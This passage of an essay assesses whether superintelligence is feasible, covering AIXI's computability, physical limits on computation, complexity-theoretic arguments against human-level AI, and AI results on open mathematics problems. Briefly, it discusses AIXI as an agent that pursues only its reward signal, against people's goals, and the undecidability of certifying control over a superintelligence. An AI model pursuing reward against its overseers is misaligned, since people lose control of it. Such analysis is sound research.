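The test is whether AIXI is limit computable, meaning that a program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. Two features of Hutter's original definition cause trouble:

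- **Ties.** With exactly two presses in the button example, trying blue first and always pressing red both have an expected reward of 1. A program can show that two values differ by calculating them precisely enough, but if they are equal, extra precision never proves it.
- **Worlds that end.** Some environments stop producing observations, and the original definition ignores rewards in any history that doesn't continue forever. Suppose one action pays 1 and then the world ends, while another pays 0.01 and the world continues with no further reward. The original AIXI chooses 0.01.

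Leike and Hutter dealt with ties by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best, and with endings by redefining AIXI so that every reward counts. The resulting agent is limit computable, which means a computer can approximate it, even if the margin shrinks towards zero over time. The statement in their abstract therefore applies to the original definition with an infinite future, where even near-optimal versions are not limit computable on some reference machines. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), includes the same result for the revised AIXI.

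This is a weak kind of approximation. The program can stop at any time and output its current answer, but it cannot calculate how far that answer is from the right one, because some short program that has produced no output so far might still turn out to fit all the observations.

Computable agents can also come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score on the Legg–Hutter measure. One way is to use a table that stores AIXI's action for each possible sequence of observations over the first few hundred steps, and do anything afterwards. If each step's reward counts for 1% less than the one before, a table covering 459 steps gets within 0.01 of AIXI's score. But with only two possible observations per step, the table needs about 10¹³⁸ entries, whereas the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. There is also no general procedure for filling it in. Like Urquhart's conversational program, the table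 exists as a mathematical object, but nobody could construct it.

Hutter proposed a finite version, AIXI-tl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per action. Arbital describes the computer it would need as finite but impossibly large. The computation required grows in proportion to t × 2^l, so each extra bit doubles it. A limit of 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, allows more than 10³⁰ programs. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would take 40,000 years to run one step of each.

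Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, described a version that runs on real computers in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011). They replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of statistical models that predict the next observation from recent ones. They also sampled possible futures instead of checking them all. The program learned several small games from experience without being given the rules, including noughts and crosses and a simplified form of poker. In a version of Pac-Man where it could see only part of the maze, it learned to find food and avoid ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are worth points.

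These results show that the procedure can work on a small scale. They are not strong evidence that it leads to superintelligence, because other learning methods could handle games of this size too. AIXI is general because it considers every program, and Veness and colleagues had to give that up.

### An agent missing from its own world

AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, but AIXI is not computable, so a world that contains AIXI is not among them. In effect, AIXI treats itself as outside the world, sending in actions and getting back observations, and has no hypothesis in which an action changes its own workings. Such an agent might drop an anvil on its own head without predicting that this would end its thinking.

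Limiting the agent's computing power still leaves it unable to model a world that it is part of. AIXI-tl needs far more than t steps to choose an action, so a world that contains it runs too slowly to be one of its hypotheses.

The omission matters most when there are several agents. Solomonoff's method can guarantee accurate predictions only if it assigns the true world some probability at the start. Suppose Alice's list of hypotheses leaves out Bob's strategy, and we add it. Alice's beliefs change, so she may choose a different strategy, which may be missing from Bob's list. Adding it can change Bob's strategy, which may then be missing from Alice's list, and this can continue without end. A solution needs lists that already contain the best strategies for agents who use those lists.

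*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a Google paper co-authored by Hutter, constructs such lists. Each hypothesis is a whole universe, a program that generates the agent's own actions as well as its observations, so the agent has to predict itself along with everything else. The programs can consult an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no program could answer unaided.

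The oracle must also answer questions about programs that consult it, which could lead to paradox. For example, a program could ask whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above one half, then output 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. Benja Fallenstein and colleagues had solved this problem in 2015 by letting the oracle answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. In this example, the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 half the time and neither answer is wrong.

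Meulemans and colleagues extended that work to agents that are part of their world. They also proved that another kind of oracle exists, which answers questions about the agent's own predictions. Agents that use this oracle must all start with the same weights and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

An agent that models itself in this way can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If the agent expects the other player to make the same choice with probability p, it scores 3p on average by cooperating and 5 − 4p by defecting. It cooperates when p is above 5/7, or about 71%, so it always cooperates with an exact copy of itself. An agent that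 regards the other player's choice as independent of its own always defects, because defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. Philosophers disagree about which of these agents is rational.

Modelling itself can also make the agent's false fears worse. It may treat merely departing from its usual behaviour as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. Meulemans and colleagues proved that, in any environment, such beliefs can make any fixed behaviour seem optimal to the agent.

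These agents are still incomputable, and they must all consult the same oracle, which in effect fixes in advance how their predictions fit together. The theory therefore shows that ideal agents can predict one another without contradiction, which is the weakest sense of feasibility. It is an open question how much of the benefit would remain if real systems could only approximate these agents.

### AIXI as an idealisation

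By Norton's test, AIXI is a good idealisation for conclusions about its score. As tables copy AIXI for longer and longer, their behaviour approaches its behaviour and their scores approach its score. In the same way, as a capsule lengthens, its shape approaches an infinite cylinder and its surface-to-volume ratio approaches the cylinder's. Departing from AIXI's choices lowers the score only slightly if it happens late enough, because the remaining rewards count for almost nothing. An early departure can lower the score far more, because on some reference machines the first action decides almost the whole score.

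AIXI is a poor guide to anything that depends on how much time and computation thinking takes. It considers every hypothesis and chooses instantly, whereas any finite agent, however powerful, has to decide which hypotheses to ignore and when to stop deliberating. The theory of AIXI does not help with either decision. It is also unclear whether real AI systems are getting closer to AIXI. The tables approach it because they copy it, but larger neural networks might approach something else.

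### Solving a problem with unlimited computing power first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gives a different reason for studying machines that nobody can build. He argues that if researchers cannot say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, they are confused about what the problem is and won't be able to solve it with limited computing power either.

His main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, and correctly concluded that a person was hidden inside. Poe also argued that no machine could play chess. Each step in a calculation follows from the one before, but a chess position does not determine the next move, so Poe did not see how gears could choose one.

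In 1950, Claude Shannon explained how a machine could play chess perfectly. It could follow every legal line of play to its end, then work backwards to find the best move. The search is finite because the rules prevent a game from going on forever. But Shannon estimated that there were about 10¹²⁰ possible games, and even a computer that checked 10¹⁸ of them a second would need more than 10⁹⁴ years. The same paper described a practical alternative, which looks only a few moves ahead and estimates how good each resulting position is, for instance by counting pieces. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, used a much-improved version of this method to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. One improvement was a way to skip lines of play that could not affect the choice of move.

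It took 47 years to get from Shannon's solution to chess, which assumed unlimited computing power, to a machine that could beat the world champion. Yudkowsky accepts that such delays are possible, and claims only that Shannon, unlike Poe, understood the task.

Computers have reached Shannon's ideal for chess positions with few pieces. Programmers start from every possible checkmate and work backwards, recording the result of best play from each position. These endgame tablebases cover all of the more than 400 trillion positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. A computer that looks up its moves in them plays these positions perfectly. Shannon put the number of positions in the full game at about 10⁴³, far too many to store, and nobody knows whether perfect play from the starting position leads to a win or a draw. Today's programs easily beat every human player without playing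 perfectly.

Engineers built superhuman chess programs without coming close to building one that plays perfectly. Similarly, a superintelligence may be possible to build even though AIXI has been proven impossible to run. But chess doesn't show that anyone will build one, because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and many of the tasks a superintelligence would face have neither.

Yudkowsky admits that the method has pitfalls. Nobody can run the program, so mistakes are harder to catch. Researchers may also assume away the part they wanted to understand. For example, they could explain how an agent safely designs its successor by supposing that the agent simulates the successor exactly. The agent would then have to be larger than its successor, which defeats the purpose of designing a more capable one. Researchers may also hide the difficulty in an undefined term. A chess formula that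 picks the move with the greatest "ideal goodness" looks precise, but nobody could program it without a definition of that term. Yudkowsky considers it a warning sign when such a paper is too easy to write.

Critics object that AIXI differs from Shannon's chess machine because it needs infinite computing power, which is different in kind from a very large amount. Shannon's search is finite, and a cut-down version could have played a passable game on hardware of the time, which was enough to refute Poe. Someone who doubts that machines can reason in general could reply to Hutter that no possible technology can run AIXI, and that a finite version would still be too slow to be useful.

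The critics are right about the comparison with chess. A chess program that searches the whole tree finishes with the right move, whereas there is no way to tell how close a program approximating AIXI has come. Even a method that would finish, given unlimited computing power, may give little idea of how to find a practical one. For example, twenty names can be sorted by trying every order until one is alphabetical, which could mean checking more than 10¹⁸ orders. Ordinary sorting methods need fewer than a hundred comparisons and work quite differently.

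Engineers can also succeed without the understanding that Yudkowsky asks for. They have trained neural networks to recognise faces without anyone first writing down a procedure for it. His argument is stronger when the aim is to know what a machine will do before anyone switches it on. Yudkowsky says nobody knows how to write a program that would be a benevolent AI, even with unlimited computing power. AIXI was the first fully specified agent whose goals researchers could show to differ from people's, because it maximises only its reward signal. This argument about its goals is conditional and does not require anyone to be able to build AIXI.

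### Pretraining as an approximation of the ideal

Genewein and colleagues suggest that present methods may already be approximating part of AIXI. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. Better predictions make it possible to compress the text into fewer bits. With a suitable code, a word that the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit to store, while a word with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Solomonoff's method is the ideal form of such compression. On this view, pretraining is a resource-limited version of that method, and it improves as models grow.

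Other researchers have shown that prediction could in principle account for most of what AIXI does. Engineers would then have to add planning, which is roughly what they do when they have a language model search through possible solutions or train it with rewards. Genewein and colleagues see this as some reason to think present methods could lead to superintelligence, but call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". They point out that current models still have trouble learning continually and planning robustly.

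That caution is justified. A predictor can improve for years and then level off well short of the ideal, because the network is too small or the training method fails to find the best settings. To show that pretraining leads towards AIXI, someone would have to measure how far the predictor still is from the ideal, and nobody can compute the ideal. Existing tests don't provide the comparison either. AIXI is a method of learning, so Genewein and colleagues say it is fair to compare it with the whole procedure for training a model, measured over a lifetime of tasks. On any particular set of tests, a more specialised method may do better than AIXI.

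Genewein and colleagues compare the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not specify how to build a modern combustion engine. The comparison is a little generous to AIXI, because Carnot's formula gives the maximum efficiency of a particular engine, so an engineer can see how much room for improvement is left. AIXI's score is also an upper limit, but nobody can calculate it or the score of any real system, and both would depend on the reference machine.

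They also acknowledge that the theory has arguably not been the main force behind modern AI, and that engineers may build a superintelligence before anyone has connected the theory to practice. The history of engines does fit this point, since steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for more than a century when Carnot worked out the limit on their efficiency.

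## Physical, logical and computational limits

No computer can run AIXI, and every other machine has limits too. As with Carnot's limit on the efficiency of engines, the important question is how much improvement each limit still allows, in this case beyond the human level.

### Energy, matter and the speed of light

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information requires energy. A stored bit can be 0 or 1, but an erased bit is always 0, so erasure reduces the memory's possible states from two to one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must compensate by gaining at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, close to room temperature, that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At this minimum, the brain's roughly 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

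Genewein and colleagues list three more physical limits. Bremermann's limit is the maximum rate at which a mass m can process information. It equals mc²/h, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. The Bekenstein bound limits an object's memory to 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits times its mass in kilograms times its radius in metres. The third limit is that no signal can travel faster than light.

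The table applies these limits to an object with the brain's mass (1.4 kg), radius (7 cm) and power supply.

| | Physical limit | Human brain, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Processing per second | 7 × 10²¹ erasures (Landauer), 2 × 10⁵⁰ bits (Bremermann) | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations |
| Memory | 3 × 10⁴² bits | 10¹⁵ bits |
| Signal speed | 300,000,000 m/s | up to about 100 m/s |

If each operation erased one bit, a computer running on 20 watts could in principle perform 7,000 to 700,000 times as many operations as the brain, based on the range Restrepo uses for the brain's processing.

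Both the brain's computing power and the amount a machine would need to match it are very uncertain. One way to estimate the brain's is to multiply the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, by how often each one passes on a signal and by the number of operations needed to imitate a signal. With 10¹⁴ synapses, ten signals a second and ten operations per signal, this gives 10¹⁶ operations a second. With a thousand operations per signal, it gives 10¹⁸. Nobody knows how much of a synapse's chemistry matters to thinking, so the true figure could lie outside this range. A machine might also do the same work without imitating the brain, as a pocket calculator does arithmetic.

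An operation on a present-day chip erases many bits. If it erased a thousand, the advantage over the brain would shrink to a factor of between 7 and 700. Real circuits also need far more than the minimum energy to be fast and reliable. But Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle avoid almost all erasure by working reversibly.

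A machine can also use more power than the brain's 20 watts. Recent AI chips perform very roughly 10¹² operations per joule, so they would need between ten kilowatts and one megawatt to match the estimates for the brain. Large data centres draw hundreds of megawatts. Estimates of how much computation could eventually be available are even less certain. Restrepo cites 10⁵⁴ operations a second as a possible eventual level. At 300 K, with one bit erased per operation, this would require about seven million times the Sun's power output. Computers that were much colder or largely reversible would need less.

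The speed of light limits how large a machine can be and still work as a unit. A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres per second takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 cm long. Light travels 450 km in that time, so a machine the size of a small country could have delays no longer than a brain's. But a chip running at three billion cycles a second would complete millions of cycles during such a delay, so distant parts would have to work largely independently.

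None of these limits can exclude human-level AI, because the brain is subject to all of them. They also don't exclude superintelligence, since they allow far more computation than the brain performs, though this doesn't prove that more computation would bring more intelligence. They exclude a maximally capable AI that, like AIXI, needs unlimited computation.

### What no program can compute

The argument from the brain assumes that a computer can do whatever a brain does. This follows from the physical Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can compute anything that a physical system can. Fox (2024) defends the thesis in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, arguing that quantum mechanics appears to describe everything in the universe, that a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and that an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer,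 though perhaps exponentially more slowly.

The thesis is not a theorem, and Genewein and colleagues mention that Roger Penrose, a well-known dissenter, has proposed that consciousness may depend on undiscovered physics that no computer could reproduce. Nobody has found such a process in the brain. It would rule out human-level AI on ordinary computers only if intelligent behaviour depended on it. Even then, engineers might build another kind of machine that used the same physics.

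Computers have provable limits. In 1936 Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write another that checks whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite, which is a contradiction. Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a program could list and that includes basic arithmetic leaves some statements about whole numbers neither provable nor disprovable.

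No machine can answer every question, because the halting problem is undecidable. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) uses this result to reject the definition of AGI as a universal problem solver. No machine meets that definition if the problems include everything anyone could ask, and if they include only problems that a machine could solve, the definition depends entirely on which problems are chosen.

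People cannot solve the halting problem either. For more than 350 years, nobody knew whether a program searching for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem would ever stop, until Andrew Wiles proved that it would not. A human-level AI doesn't have to do better than people, and a superintelligence only has to settle more cases than they can.

Penrose has argued that Gödel's theorem does not limit people, because we can see that a statement the axioms cannot prove is true. But we can see this only if we know that the axioms are consistent, and a machine that assumed this could reach the same conclusion.

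### Hard problems with easy cases

Some problems that computers can solve in principle would take far too long in practice. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes to choose from, and the number grows very rapidly as cities are added. Finding the shortest route is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve all cases of an NP-hard problem quickly.

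This belief is unproven. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations, produced with AI, of a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. Refuting it would mean that certain hard problems can be solved in less than exponential time, but solving them could still be very slow.

The belief that no fast method can always find the shortest route through a set of points is about the worst case. In 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. When an exact answer takes too long, an approximate one is often good enough. For ordinary distances, a fast method devised in the 1970s guarantees a route at most 50% longer than the shortest one.

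Genewein and colleagues describe many theoretical limits on superintelligence as "somewhat vacuous in practice". Their example is chess, which programs can play extremely well without an exhaustive search. They also write that a superintelligence will not be able to play provably perfect chess, which is probably right but has not been proved. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play in draughts leads to a draw, and they examined only about 10¹⁴ of the game's roughly 5 × 10²⁰ positions to do so. The theorems about the difficulty of chess concern boards of every size, so they do not establish how hard chess is on the ordinary board.

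To matter more in practice, a limit would also have to rule out good approximations, and a few results do. Suppose a computer has to choose true or false for many variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each of which mentions three variables and fails for only one of their eight combinations. Random choices satisfy seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that even when all the conditions can be satisfied together, no fast method can guarantee noticeably more than seven-eighths, unless NP-hard problems have a fast solution. This result too concerns the worst case, and engineers routinely solve problems of this kind with huge numbers of variables when they check chip designs.

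### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, apply complexity theory directly to human-level AI. They claim to prove that training a machine on data to behave like a person is intractable, even under ideal conditions.

Their imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, can collect error-free examples of what people do in different situations and use any training method, present or future. A program that imitates people is certain to exist, and the engineer has to find one within a given length. The program only has to choose human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would, and the engineer only needs a small chance of finding it.

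The proof compares this task with an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is intractable. The proof then runs as follows:

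1. Suppose that some fast training method succeeds at Dr Ingenia's task.
2. Give it the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and each label as a person's behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on new strings. Repeat the training and testing many times, and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, the labels are predictable. Otherwise they are not.
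5. The training method therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such method exists.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the near future will be "at best decoys", which differ from people in an enormous number of situations however impressive they seem.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the second step. The proof assumes that the training method works on human behaviour, but the labelled strings can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly, such as a cryptographic function designed to look random. A method could learn from people and fail on those strings without contradiction. The proof works if the method has to learn from every such source, but then it shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which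 computer scientists already knew.

To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With no other changes, the proof would imply that no machine can learn to classify these photographs, but a neural network did so in 2012. It would also imply that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Machines can learn these tasks because the data have structure. Photographs have regularities that suit certain networks, and chess players follow the rules of chess. Van Rooij and colleagues might reply that people can follow any procedure with pen and paper, so human behaviour can include any computation. Guerzhoy answers that people would write down the intermediate steps, and a machine could learn from them. If the data left out the steps, learning might be impossible, but for an uninteresting reason.

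Guerzhoy's objection defeats the conclusion about human-like AI. van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task because they removed errors and bias from the data. But they also removed whatever makes human behaviour different from arbitrary data, which could make their version of the task much harder than the real one. The objection doesn't affect their weaker claim that human-level AI isn't inevitable just because human thinking is computable. Guerzhoy agrees with that claim, and has not shown that human behaviour is easy to learn. Children do learn a great deal from limited examples, which suggests that human behaviour has some learnable structure, though children start with brains shaped by evolution.

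Even a valid proof would apply only to machines that learn by imitating people. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, without copying human games. A superintelligence might acquire some of its abilities in a similar way.

### Building a machine and certifying it

Majumdar also argues that no computable procedure can correctly certify in every case whether a machine is an AGI. The argument draws on Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

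*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* reproduces the standard proof. Applied to AGI, the proof supposes that a checker can decide whether any given program is an AGI. Given a program A that is an AGI and any other program P, we can write a new program that runs P and then, if P stops, behaves exactly like A. This new program is an AGI if P stops, but not if P runs forever, because it then never starts behaving like A. The checker's answer would therefore tell us whether P stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every P, so the checker cannot exist.

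This result does not rule out building an AGI. The proof in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) requires at least one program with the property in question, because if no program could be an AGI, a checker that always answered "no" would always be right. Rice's theorem also implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether it sorts lists correctly, yet programmers write sorting programs and prove that particular ones work.

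Fox stresses this difference between judging every machine and judging one in response to Alfonseca and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that guaranteeing control over a superintelligence would require solving the halting problem. Fox also points out that Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes, not how. It doesn't cover the number of internal states a program has, for example, which anyone can count, or the program's running time.

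Majumdar's definition of AGI includes limits on time and other resources. With a time limit, the proof above no longer works as it stands, because the new program might spend too long running P and miss its deadline even if P stops. If the definition also uses a finite list of tasks, a checker can run the machine on each one until time is up. If the list is endless, certification may still be impossible, but examiners cannot test a person on every task in an endless list either.

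Majumdar concludes that a self-improving AI cannot rely on certifying its own general intelligence. It could still improve by testing each new version, as engineers do, and accepting some risk of error. The limit matters more to anyone who wants proof that a machine is safe. They cannot count on a checker that works on every machine, so they would need a machine designed to make that proof possible.

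### Missing information and slow experiments

Some limits come from the world rather than the machine. Suppose someone encrypts a five-letter message with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message. Every possible five-letter message has a key that would have produced the same encrypted text, and all the keys are equally likely. Without the key, even a maximally capable AI could learn only the message's length from the encrypted text.

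Chaos makes the future hard to predict. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, forecasting 20 days further ahead requires initial measurements about a thousand times as accurate. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala discusses writers who conclude from such cases that extra intelligence soon stops being useful. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but replies that people may not be close to them.

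Research on human experts suggests where a machine could do better. Sotala describes a fire lieutenant who ordered a crew out of a house just before the floor collapsed. The fire was in a basement the lieutenant did not know about, but the room was too hot and too quiet for an ordinary kitchen fire. People develop this kind of judgement through practice with good feedback. In a 1992 review, James Shanteau listed weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges among the experts who perform well, and parole officers, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists among those who perform badly.

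A machine can practise far more than any person where feedback is fast and accurate. Where experts perform badly, how much better a machine could do depends on why they perform badly. A machine with complete records could do much better than parole officers if their problem is that they seldom find out what happened to the people they released, but not if the outcomes depend mostly on chance events after release. Sotala concludes that AI could substantially exceed human intelligence, and that a rapid rise to strong abilities "cannot be ruled out", which is a weaker claim than that it is likely.

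Experiments also take time. Suppose a research project needs two years of thinking and eight years of trials. A machine that thought instantly would cut the total only from ten years to eight. If its better hypotheses also halved the trials needed, the total would fall to four. But a study that must follow patients for ten years takes ten years however clever the researchers are. Genewein and colleagues expect a superintelligence to finish in about a year what the group of experts they compare it with does in ten, so their definition has to allow exceptions for such studies.

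Alexander Lerchner has hypothesised that AI trained mainly on human writing may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts. On this view, a model trained only on science from before Newton probably could not work out general relativity. But people who had only that science did not work it out either, and physicists later had two centuries of new observations and mathematics to draw on. The example is better evidence that discovery needs new data than that machines cannot form new concepts.

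### From general limits to particular feats

A superintelligence could not know or do everything, but it is much harder to show that it could not do a particular thing. Genewein and colleagues write that the known limits do not easily settle whether it could, for example, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate.

One part of restoring the climate is removing the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air. The atmosphere holds roughly 1,100 billion tonnes more than it did before industrialisation. The thermodynamic minimum for separating a tonne from the air is about 0.45 billion joules, or 5 × 10²⁰ joules for the total, which is less than the world's energy use in a year. Real equipment needs several times the minimum, and the oceans would release some of the gas they have absorbed. The removal is therefore physically possible, but the calculation doesn't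 show whether anyone could find a method cheap enough to use at that scale.

Theory may not be able to predict how good the best practical method will be. Genewein and colleagues give the example of compressing data with some loss of detail, where no general procedure can determine in advance how much detail a shorter program could preserve, and the only way to find out is to run programs. They expect the same of many abilities of advanced AI, and recommend starting from measurements of real systems and supplementing them with theory.

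## Tests of what existing AI systems can do

If a machine completes a task, present methods are enough for that task, so it is feasible in the most demanding of the four senses. The result's implications for superintelligence depend on whom the machine outperformed and what else it can do.

### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of AI systems because no model can have memorised the answers, and because they compare AI with every mathematician who has tried to solve them. In 2026, AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems.

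The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether they allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September an unreleased OpenAI model proved that they do if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the solution as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti, speeding up as it shrinks while its energy stays finite.

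About 10,000 copies of the model, called agents, worked at the same time in the group that found the proof. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they sent one another 2.7 million messages. They finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

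OpenAI's staff steered the agents a good deal. They started agents on every open Millennium Prize problem, each of which carries a $1 million award. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also passed useful ideas between the groups. Because OpenAI cut short the attempts on the remaining Millennium problems, the run provides little evidence about how agents would do on them.

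Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort cost "millions of dollars" and led to a dispute over credit. The mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had already solved a related problem with help from AI. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

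Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours worked 880,000 hours in total, about as many as one person works in 440 years. Genewein and colleagues would call a machine superintelligent only if it reliably beat tens of thousands of coordinated experts who had ten years to spend on a problem. The agents beat the mathematicians who had tried to solve Navier–Stokes, but nobody has ever assigned that many people to it, so we cannot tell whether the agents would have beaten a group of that size.

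For the translation into Lean, the human time is only an estimate. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a blog post, estimates that the job would take people 132,800 hours, nearly 8,000 times the 17 hours that the AI took. The post assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of an undergraduate textbook. It also compares hours of labour with hours on the clock, although many copies of a model can work during the same hour. Even a tenth of the estimated human time would be more than six years of full-time work for one person.

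The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. The model did raise the minimum share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

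By October AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edges of the region where they can occur. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more than people have ever written in the language. Volunteers checked it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they first separated the statement of the hypothesis from the proof and used two independent tools to confirm that the code proves exactly that statement. Several separately written programs then checked the steps. Two of those programs have been formally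 proven unable to accept a false proof.

Alpöge and Claude solved the problem together, so the result does not show what Claude could have done alone. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that Alpöge contributed more at the start.

The invariant subspace problem is better evidence about a machine's own ability. Any linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space maps some line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind used in quantum mechanics, similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. In December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page counterexample, signed by Claude. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto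 una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an internal model found the argument, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and helped improve the writing. The model drew on a construction from an OpenAI result published a month earlier.

The counterexample is the limit of a series of simpler transformations, each of which maps a finite-dimensional part of the space into itself. The limit has no such part, so it lacks a property that every member of the series has, much like the limit systems that Norton warns about. Human experts had found the problem difficult to get right. In 2013 two specialists announced a proof of the opposite answer, then withdrew it after others found a gap within days. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reran Claude's proof through three independent checkers.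 It also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces and not the more general Banach spaces, for which mathematicians have had counterexamples since the 1980s.

These results show superhuman performance at proving precisely stated theorems, but mathematicians do more than that. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett quotes, said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people understanding, so they don't count the 17 million lines as one. Their definition doesn't affect whether the hypothesis is true, but explaining a proof is a separate ability that deserves its own test. Human experts did that work for the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens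 Now?* (2026).

Famous solutions also show what AI can do at its best, but readers can only tell how often it succeeds if researchers report its failures too. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which mathematicians tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. One of the mathematicians thought an expert might have obtained any single result in a few months. The system's breadth was more unusual, since few people could work in so many areas.

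AI systems also show some breadth beyond mathematics. Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) reports results in theoretical physics by Claude Fable 5.2, a model the company has released. But theoretical physics is close to mathematics, so success there is weaker evidence of breadth than success at, say, running a laboratory would be.

### Diagnosis against doctors

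In medicine, AI can be compared directly with people, although the result depends heavily on which people are tested and what resources they may use. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis.

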